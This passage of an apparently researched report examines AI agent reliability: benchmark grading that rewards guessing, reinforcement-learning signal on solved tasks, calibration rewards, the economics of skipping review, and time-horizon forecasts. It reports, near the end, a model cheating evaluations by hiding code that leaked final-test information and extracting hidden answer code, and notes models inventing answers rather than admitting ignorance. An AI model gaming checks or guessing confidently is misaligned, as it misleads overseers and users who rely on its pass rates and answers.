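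Results from 2026 fit that distinction between visible and silent errors, although none of the experiments set out to measure recovery. Agents coped well with the mild tool faults in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, which were visible to them. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had no error messages and could barely tell good software changes from bad ones. An agent that cannot tell its change is wrong has no reason to repair it.

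Better recovery from errors lowers κ, but so does a mixture of easy and hard tasks or of skilled and less skilled people. Hamilton's comparison with people would otherwise be the most direct evidence that they recover better than models do. Zhao proposes a cleaner experiment in which an agent attempts the same task at several lengths, with many runs of each version and an error inserted at a known point in some of them. Comparing runs with and without the error would show how often the agent recovers, and comparing the lengths would show whether its risk of failure really changes as it works.

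## What training and benchmarks reward

Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and they compare finished models by their benchmark scores. Models may seldom admit doubt or succeed consistently at the same task if neither the rewards nor the scores favour doing so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, make this argument about doubt in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

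### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues start their explanation with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let a model work them out from other examples. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Such guessing also makes a model inconsistent, since each run may produce a different answer.

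A trained model could decline to answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge, but it rarely does. Kalai and colleagues blame the way most tests are graded. Suppose a model assigns its best answer a probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, answering earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets eight right. If only correct answers earn points, the second model scores 68 and the first scores 60, even though the second gave 32 wrong answers and the first gave none.

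Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its rubric may rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which score a model's answers during training. If a reward model gives higher scores to confident, detailed text, training will encourage the language model to invent details.

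### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to put a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. Answering then beats abstaining only if

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t and simplifying gives p > t, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the target. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, which appears to be a slip.) With a target of 75%, the model that guessed would score 68 − 96 = −28, and the model that admitted ignorance would still score 60.

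Several school and university entrance exams have used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state openly how confident a model should be before it answers, because the right amount of caution depends on the grading. They also want this confidence target included in the main benchmarks. A separate hallucination test would do little good if a cautious model still scored worse on every leaderboard that buyers look at.

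The argument explains how a test-taker can maximise its score, but it doesn't establish that benchmark scores made models behave this way. Developers can train on private rewards with different rules, and Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which new scoring changed a model's behaviour.

Later results suggest that changing the instructions is not enough. Jackson and colleagues' net score on AA-Omniscience uses the same rule with a target of 50%. GPT-5 rarely abstained, even though it was told that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. A model that has learned to guess may keep guessing when told that the scoring has changed, so the fix probably has to come through training. Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate shows that a developer can produce a model that declines more often, although we can't tell from the score how Google did it.

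Right-or-wrong grading explains guessing better than it explains stated confidence. A model that answers correctly and adds that it is 20% sure earns the same point as one that claims certainty, so this grading gives a model no reason to overstate its confidence or to report it accurately.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is crude. Errors differ in size, and a model can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. An agent can abstain by stopping to ask for help, but SWE-bench scores that as zero, the same as a broken software change. The right penalty depends on the job, since a mistaken payment does more harm than a mediocre restaurant recommendation. Kalai and colleagues regard matching penalties to real harm as impractical and accept that a benchmark's confidence targets would be somewhat arbitrary.

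### Training on tasks that software can check

The incentive relevant to consistency comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task, software checks the result against a known answer or a set of tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues describe this method as the key driver of recent reasoning models.

The lag in reliability is puzzling because the training method maximises the average chance of success on a single attempt. That average reaches 100% only when the model solves every task every time, so rewarding single-run success should also make the model more consistent, even if no developer aims for that.

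In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On the Minerva problem set, a large base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

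Yue and colleagues conclude that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Their chart of success rates on individual problems is more relevant to reliability. After training, a small Qwen model solved more Minerva problems nearly every time and fewer only 10% or 20% of the time, but the number it never solved also grew. They did not calculate outcome consistency, but both increases would raise it. If a task's success rate goes from 20% to 90%, its consistency score rises from 0.36 to 0.64. The score would rise to 1 if the success rate fell from 20% to zero, even though the user would be worse off.

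*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a newer small Qwen model on five benchmarks and found no such reversal with up to 32 attempts. Training with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, raised accuracy from 19% to 43% and pass@32 from 63% to 69%. Accuracy rose from 31% to 61% of pass@32, which means the model became much more repeatable as well as more capable. These results come from a single training run, and the reversals that Yue and colleagues found sometimes needed hundreds of attempts.

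Two theoretical papers explain how training might make a model lose the ability to solve some problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats problems as sharing a set of solution strategies, with training shifting probability toward the strategies that succeed more often than average. Problems that can be solved only by a below-average strategy then become harder for the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that training samples too few attempts at some problems and commits the model to a wrong answer. It is disputed whether the base model sets a ceiling on what the trained model can solve, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it doesn't. The dispute matters less for consistency, since both sides accept that training makes single attempts succeed more often.

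Training still leaves much of the possible gain unrealised. Yue and colleagues tried six training methods, and each left the model's accuracy more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Lucky guesses may account for part of that gap, though a manual check of the hardest problems found valid reasoning in most cases. Milletarì and Kundu found that training mostly made their agent more consistent at business tasks it could already do, but they warn that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what further training can achieve.

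A model that does well on single attempts can still be inconsistent. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026) reports that a planning model for embodied agents, such as robots, had an accuracy of about 85% on a set of 100 tasks before reinforcement learning. The model solved 61% of the tasks in all ten attempts, 36% in some and 3% in none. About four fifths of its failed attempts were therefore on tasks it sometimes solved.

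### Why the pressure fades near the top

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, often eight. Each success counts as 1 and each failure as 0. The "advantage" of an attempt, which determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely, is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If four of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. If seven succeed, each success has +0.38 and the failure has −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

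A task with a success rate of 99% produces eight successes out of eight 92% of the time (0.99⁸).

| Chance of success on the task | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% |

When a rare failure does occur, it has a large advantage, which makes up for some of the lost signal, but the average push toward successful attempts is still about 18 times weaker at a 99% success rate than at 50%. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) also finds that the signal peaks when half the attempts succeed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes the same zero signal in training agents to use tools.

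The incentive to improve a task would fade somewhat under any method that maximises accuracy, because a task at 99% has only one point left to gain. Improving it to 99.9% adds 0.9 points, while improving another task from 50% to 60% adds 10. But the smaller gain matters far more for an agent that must get many steps right in a row.

Groups with no signal also waste computing time, so researchers try to avoid them. According to *Selective Rollout* (2026), the DAPO method discards such groups after the attempts finish and replaces them with new tasks, while GRESO predicts which tasks will produce such groups and skips those tasks. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps only tasks of intermediate predicted difficulty. For its training experiments, *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) removed maze and Sudoku problems that were too easy or too hard.

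Filtering out tasks that a model passes eight times out of eight saves time if the aim is higher accuracy, but eight attempts are a weak test of whether the model has solved a task. A model that fails a task once in 20 runs will pass all eight attempts about two times in three, and the filter would then drop the task. A company is unlikely to consider an agent finished if it gets one invoice in 20 wrong.

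Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether solved tasks are still useful for training in *Save Your Saturated Data*. They kept only the roughly 4,300 mathematics problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO on these problems raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 28.2 to 28.9 for a small Qwen model and from 35.8 to 38.7 for a larger one. They then had the model write two deliberately wrong solutions for each group of eight, which restored a contrast between good and bad attempts. With this change, the scores reached 31.5 and 41.2.

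Raising the temperature to get more varied attempts helped the smaller model slightly, but the larger one did worse than with ordinary GRPO. Rewording the problems gave worse results than GRPO for both models. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on other benchmarks, so it is unclear whether any of these methods made the model more dependable on tasks it had already mastered, or less sensitive to wording.

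### Training for one success or for all

Many researchers worry that this training makes models too repetitive. *POPE* (2026) describes how getting better at problems a model can already solve competes with progress on new ones. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes growing interest in training directly for pass@k, which rewards a group of attempts if at least one succeeds. The aim is to keep the model's attempts diverse so that it finds more solutions.

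Training for pass^k would do the reverse. For a task with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The slope of each measure is the rate at which it rises as p increases. Accuracy has a slope of 1, and the slopes of pass@k and pass^k for k = 8 are as follows.

| Success rate | Training for pass@8 | Training for accuracy | Training for pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 1 | almost 0 |
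| 50% | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 90% | almost 0 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 99% | almost 0 | 1 | 7.5 |

Training for pass@8, which requires at least one of eight attempts to succeed, gives almost no weight to tasks the model already solves nine times out of ten. Training for pass^8, which requires all eight to succeed, gives most of its weight to those tasks and little to hard ones. A developer could train for ability first with pass@8, then for repeatability with pass^8. But training for pass^8 still requires examples of failure, and at a success rate of 99%, most groups of eight attempts contain none.

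Training directly for a metric may also not be the best way to raise it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a higher pass@16 score for its own method than for one that trains directly for pass@16. Similarly, another method could raise pass^k more than training directly for it would.

Researchers use pass^k to evaluate agents after training. *WRIT* (2026), for example, reports pass^4 for small open models that it trains to converse with users. The models learn by imitating recorded conversations and are not rewarded for succeeding four times in a row, so their scores cannot show what a pass^k reward would achieve.

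### How rewards change stated confidence

Pretraining tends to produce good calibration as a side effect. It penalises a model for assigning low probability to the text that comes next. If a model were systematically overconfident, shifting its probabilities would reduce the penalty, so training would move them in that direction. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints the report's calibration plots as evidence that post-training can undo calibration. The plots show the model's internal probabilities, which may differ from the confidence it states in words.

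Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, studied stated confidence and tried to repair it. They trained an open model with seven billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, to give both an answer and a confidence, q. The reward was

y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as p² − (q − p)². The model does best by reporting q = p, and then by choosing the answer with the highest p. A reward based on the Brier score alone would let the model cheat by giving an answer it knew to be wrong with 0% confidence. Here, that earns nothing, while an answer with a 30% chance of being right and an honest confidence earns 0.09 on average.

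One set of training questions came from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be uncertain. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Training and test | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
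|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Correctness and Brier, HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| None, other datasets | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Correctness only, other datasets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier, other datasets | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness, hurts calibration. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 under this training, but because accuracy rose. A model that reported 100% confidence on every question would have a calibration error and a Brier score equal to its failure rate, here 0.37, and an AUROC of 0.50. The trained model matches all three values, so its confidence had become practically useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.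 On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and improved both discrimination and calibration. Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the prompt did. Prompting the model rewarded only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence score lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

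On mathematics, the method was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than a separate model trained to judge them (an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.78). Its calibration error on unfamiliar datasets was still large, at 0.21. The experiments used one fairly small model and questions with short answers, so it is unclear whether the same reward would help an agent judge an hour of software work.

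### Did developers aim at calibration?

Rabanser and colleagues found uneven progress across their measures. They suggest that calibration and safety improved because developers deliberately optimised for them, and they recommend that developers also optimise for consistency and discrimination.

Damani and colleagues' experiment somewhat supports the claim about calibration. When training rewarded only correctness, the model expressed certainty in every answer, so the more realistic confidence of newer models probably has another cause in their training. That cause need not have been a calibration reward, since developers might have trained models to sound less certain because users preferred it. Higher accuracy would also have reduced overconfidence on its own.

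This account explains the lack of progress on discrimination less well. In the experiment, the reward that improved calibration also raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.69. If developers had used a similar reward on agent tasks, discrimination should have improved too. An improvement in calibration alone suggests a cruder change, such as lower confidence ratings on every task.

Training has rewarded consistency to some extent, because rewarding success on a single run also rewards repeating that success. This effect fades as the success rate on a task approaches 100%. Developers have probably had little reason to pursue the last few percentage points on tasks their models usually solve.

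A drop in rule violations is also weak evidence that the developer deliberately aimed to reduce them, because a model that follows instructions better in general will break fewer rules even without training on those rules.

Rabanser and colleagues' inference about developers' intentions is plausible but unconfirmed. Training records showing which rewards a developer used, and when, would help to confirm it, as would measurements of the same model before and after each stage of training. The best evidence would come from training two copies of a model identically except for one reward, then comparing their calibration and consistency. Rabanser and colleagues had no such information about the commercial models they tested. OpenAI has published a before-and-after comparison for GPT-4, which shows calibration getting worse. Damani and colleagues made the controlled comparison for calibration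 on a small open model.

### One score from one run

Developers have little commercial reason to improve reliability when benchmark reports leave it out. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* notes that many papers report only accuracy, too often from a single run, and rarely state the number of runs. A leaderboard based on such results would rank two agents with the same accuracy as equals, even if only one of them performs consistently from run to run.

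Reporting a single run also rewards luck. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer who runs the benchmark three times and publishes the best result gains about 1.3 points on average. A reader who sees only the published score cannot tell whether this happened.

In March 2026, Princeton University researchers asked the US standards institute to make repeated runs a basic requirement in its guidance on benchmark evaluations. The draft guidance treated the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers also said that developers should not present a single run as proof of reliable capability, and that reports should show how results on each task vary between runs.

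Five runs cost about five times as much as one, which is an obstacle for long agent tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that new measures can be gamed. A developer could raise outcome consistency by making an agent fail its borderline tasks every time. Failing a task never raises pass^k, so pass^k is safer to publish alongside accuracy.

However, pass^k has the same flaw that Kalai and colleagues find in accuracy. An agent that hands a task back to its user gets no credit, so it scores the same as one that refunds the wrong customer. A benchmark could run every task several times, report pass^k, and separately subtract a stated penalty for wrong results but not for tasks handed back. This would favor agents that succeed consistently and stop when they are likely to fail.

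## Forecasts of when agents can work without review

Any forecast of when agents can work without review has to assume what success rate is good enough. Forecasters mostly use 50% or 80%, the two rates on METR's time-horizon charts. An employer would choose a rate by comparing the cost of checking a result with the damage from an uncaught mistake, and would often need a much higher one.

### When skipping review pays

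Suppose that reviewing a finished task costs c and always catches a failure, and that an uncaught failure costs L more than one caught in time. If the agent fails a share f of its tasks, leaving a task unreviewed costs f × L on average. Skipping review pays only if

f < c / L

| Cost of a review | Extra cost of an uncaught failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $20 | 75% |
| $5 | $100 | 95% |
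| $5 | $5,000 | 99.9% |
| $5 | $500,000 | 99.999% |

The same agent can therefore be good enough for one job and far too unreliable for another. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan ask for 99.9% to 99.999% reliability in high-stakes work, which corresponds to the last two rows. According to Princeton University's tracker, 90% success with unpredictable failures is unacceptable for automation. By this rule, that judgment is right if an uncaught failure costs more than ten times as much as a review, and too strict if it costs less.

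Reversible mistakes have a smaller L. If a shop can recover a wrong $100 refund with $20 of staff time, the highest acceptable failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, provided someone notices the error soon enough. The acceptable rate also doubles if the reviewer catches only half of the failures, because the same $5 then prevents half as much damage.

The rule also applies to long jobs. Suppose an agent does a job that would take a person eight hours, and reviewing it takes one hour. If a colleague loses eight hours by building on a faulty result, the limit is one failure in eight jobs, or 12.5%. An agent with an 80% horizon of eight hours fails about 20% of such jobs, so its work would still need review.

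Good discrimination also saves money. In the earlier example, the agent fails ten of 100 tasks and the user has time to review 20. If each review costs $5 and each missed failure costs $100, reviewing everything costs $500 and reviewing nothing costs $1,000. If the agent's confidence scores place eight of the ten failures among the 20 reviewed tasks, the user pays $100 for reviews and loses $200 to the two missed failures, for a total of $300. If the scores are no better than chance, the user misses eight failures and the total is $900. With good discrimination, the user can leave most of the work unreviewed even though the agent's overall failure rate is twice the 5% limit.

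The number of tasks doesn't change the rule as long as the losses from each failure are just added together. It matters when one failure spoils the whole batch, as a wrong entry might spoil a tax return. A batch of 100 independent tasks, each with a 99% chance of success, then has a 37% chance of succeeding, the same as the earlier chain of 100 steps.

An employer also has to know the failure rate. If an agent passes 59 trial runs in a row, the employer can be 95% confident that it fails less than 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The trial tasks must resemble the real ones, and a new model or harness may require a new trial.

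### How much review agents get today

Agents at AI companies already do long pieces of work, but people still steer much of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. Intervening is different from reviewing, since a researcher might correct an agent halfway through and then accept the result unread, or let the agent finish alone and then inspect the result closely.

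According to the second edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), agents working on their own succeeded on 46% of two- to four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure. It also reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

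OpenAI's researchers nevertheless value these agents highly. When researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. An agent that fails half of its longer tasks can still save a lot of time if a competent person catches the failures.

Close review is getting harder as agents produce more work. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents' working time at OpenAI has risen from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. No one can check almost six days of work every day as carefully as their own, so some of it presumably gets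 only a light review. According to the report, OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved.

The broadest evidence on supervision comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and with its API. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

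Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise: new users check each action before the agent takes it, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something seems wrong. This resembles the selective review in the example of 100 tasks, except that the user has to spot the doubtful cases. Claude Code helps to some extent by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions, however, that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

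Outside Claude Code, Anthropic could see only individual tool calls. Claude classified almost a million of them and judged that 73% had a human involved in some way. Involvement was more common on the simplest tasks (87%) than on highly complex ones (67%), possibly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and because a larger share of complex tasks may come from experienced users. Anthropic may have missed reviews that took place later, in its customers' own systems.

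Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. If these actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 calls would still have a 55% chance of including at least one. But they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, where a developer could require approval for those actions alone.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, while Claude Code's working time per turn was about 42 minutes even at the 99.9th percentile. Anthropic notes that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the horizon measures how long tasks take humans. The comparison also leaves out the consequences of failure. An agent fails half of the tasks at its 50% horizon, so users who keep checking its work may be judging their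 risks correctly. Data from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence for an overhang. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

### How fast the 80% horizon is growing

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. Estimates for the 50% horizon are similar, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's original chart. If both horizons grow at about the same pace, agents must be succeeding more often at any given task length. The success rates OpenAI reports for its own research tasks also rose at fixed task lengths.

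The 80% horizon reported for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. The table shows when it would reach a working day and a working week if it kept growing at a constant rate. The last row starts from four hours, the figure that the technology writer Ramez Naam gives for the same model.

| Start in May 2026 | Doubling time | 8 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours | 4.2 months | end of October 2026 | August 2027 |
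| 3.1 hours | 7 months | early 2027 | mid 2028 |
| 4 hours | 4.2 months | September 2026 | July 2027 |

METR earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, based on data going back to 2019. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, so progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 looked faster.

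Errors in the human task times affect the estimated time horizons more than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain estimates of task length. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, that would move each date in the table by about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

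Growth might also slow because lengthening tasks by the same multiple does not always make them harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading 80% horizons stayed below about half an hour until the end of 2025, so extrapolating from those earlier gains may overestimate how fast horizons will grow on longer tasks.

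Even steady growth takes a long time to produce very high reliability. On METR's curve, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) at a fixed task length by about 1.5, based on Opus 4.5's published horizons. Going from 80% success (odds of 4) to 99% (odds of 99) then takes almost eight doublings, or 33 months at the institute's pace. Going from 80% to 99.9% takes 57 months. If the curve were steep enough for the odds to double each time, these periods would be 19 and 33 months. All four figures assume that the curve keeps its shape at success rates too high for METR's suite to measure.

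### Whether any agent has reached eight hours

On 20 November 2026, three weeks after the earlier of the table's two dates for a 3.1-hour start, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title describes these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". METR had warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on its previous task suite, and the new suite adds much longer tasks.

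Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task it can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline horizons are normally the task lengths at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time. If the Astra figure is also a 50% horizon, and the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is within the range for earlier agents (0.09 to 0.25), its 80% horizon would be between about four and ten hours. The report therefore does not settle whether Astra succeeds at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time.

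The new results also include tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Software can test a program at almost no cost, but judging a research plan takes an expert's time. Agents therefore seem weakest at some of the work where skipping review would save the most.

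Automatic checks can fail too, because an agent may satisfy the check without doing the work. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the final tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. A company that replaced human review with tests would face the same problem, and it could not infer from a high pass rate how often the work was sound.

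### Benchmarks and work inside companies

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on benchmarks are far longer than those on real work. He estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, using figures the companies published about their own staff's use of agents. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model ability, are 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate and 41 times as long as the Google one.

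A rough check is to place each of OpenAI's published success rates at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draw METR's curve through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The result for October agrees with Naam's figure and supports his claim that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown slowly, even though the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months. But the calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of 15 minutes, and small changes in the data can change the result a lot. If agents had succeeded at 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the same method would give a longer 80% horizon, 36 minutes, even though the agents would have done worse.

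Several differences between the two kinds of task help explain the gap. METR times people who are skilled in general, while an expert who knows the code may finish up to ten times as fast. The same task would then count as several hours in METR's suite and well under an hour at OpenAI. Naam points out that benchmarks also favour tasks with a clear right answer. If researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate at a given length will understate the progress. OpenAI's figures also combine kinds of work with success rates from 25% to 79%, which shortens the 80% horizon.

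If the ratio between benchmark and real horizons were fixed, agents would reach each horizon later, but their progress would be just as fast. Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to eight hours takes about five doublings. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, agents would reach 80% success on day-long tasks at OpenAI in mid 2028. With a doubling time of seven months, they would reach it in the second half of 2029. Naam expects it to take longer because he finds that real horizons are growing more slowly than benchmark horizons. His evidence covers only June to October, and the mix of tasks may have changed during that time.

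### Forecasts based on 50% and 80% success

The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, use an 80% success rate. Naam describes a chart in which agents could complete tasks of several months by late 2026 and of more than a year by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts. In a LessWrong discussion, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a reader noted that the chart's fastest curve reached four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was then 25 minutes, and the reader could not see how any model would be eight times better that year. The best published value for 2025 was about half an hour, but Mythos Preview's reported 3.1 hours came only about five months later.

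Forecasts of 50% success have instead been too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Soon afterwards, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra did not take that estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but by March she thought her forecast much too low. The horizon of a working week attributed to Astra in November is close to her upper value of about 40 hours. Within about a year, one forecast proved too optimistic about 80% success and another too cautious about 50% success. Evidence that agents can sometimes do very long tasks is therefore a poor reason to predict an earlier date for when they will usually succeed at them.

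*METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027. Its author calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributes the acceleration to reinforcement learning. The author expects a slowdown because companies cannot expand that training as quickly once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November still amounts to about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then. Even with a slowdown, the author's median estimate is three years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. That estimate is based on the 50% horizon, the length of task that agents complete half the time, so it is weak evidence about when they can work without review.

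### Forecasts of automated research

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. OpenAI says the system is meant to work under human supervision. The target is for what the system will be able to do, so OpenAI could meet it with an agent whose results still need checking.

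Zvi Mowshowitz suggests a shorter timeline in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. He relies on a study in which METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. He writes that a simple extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear.

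Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

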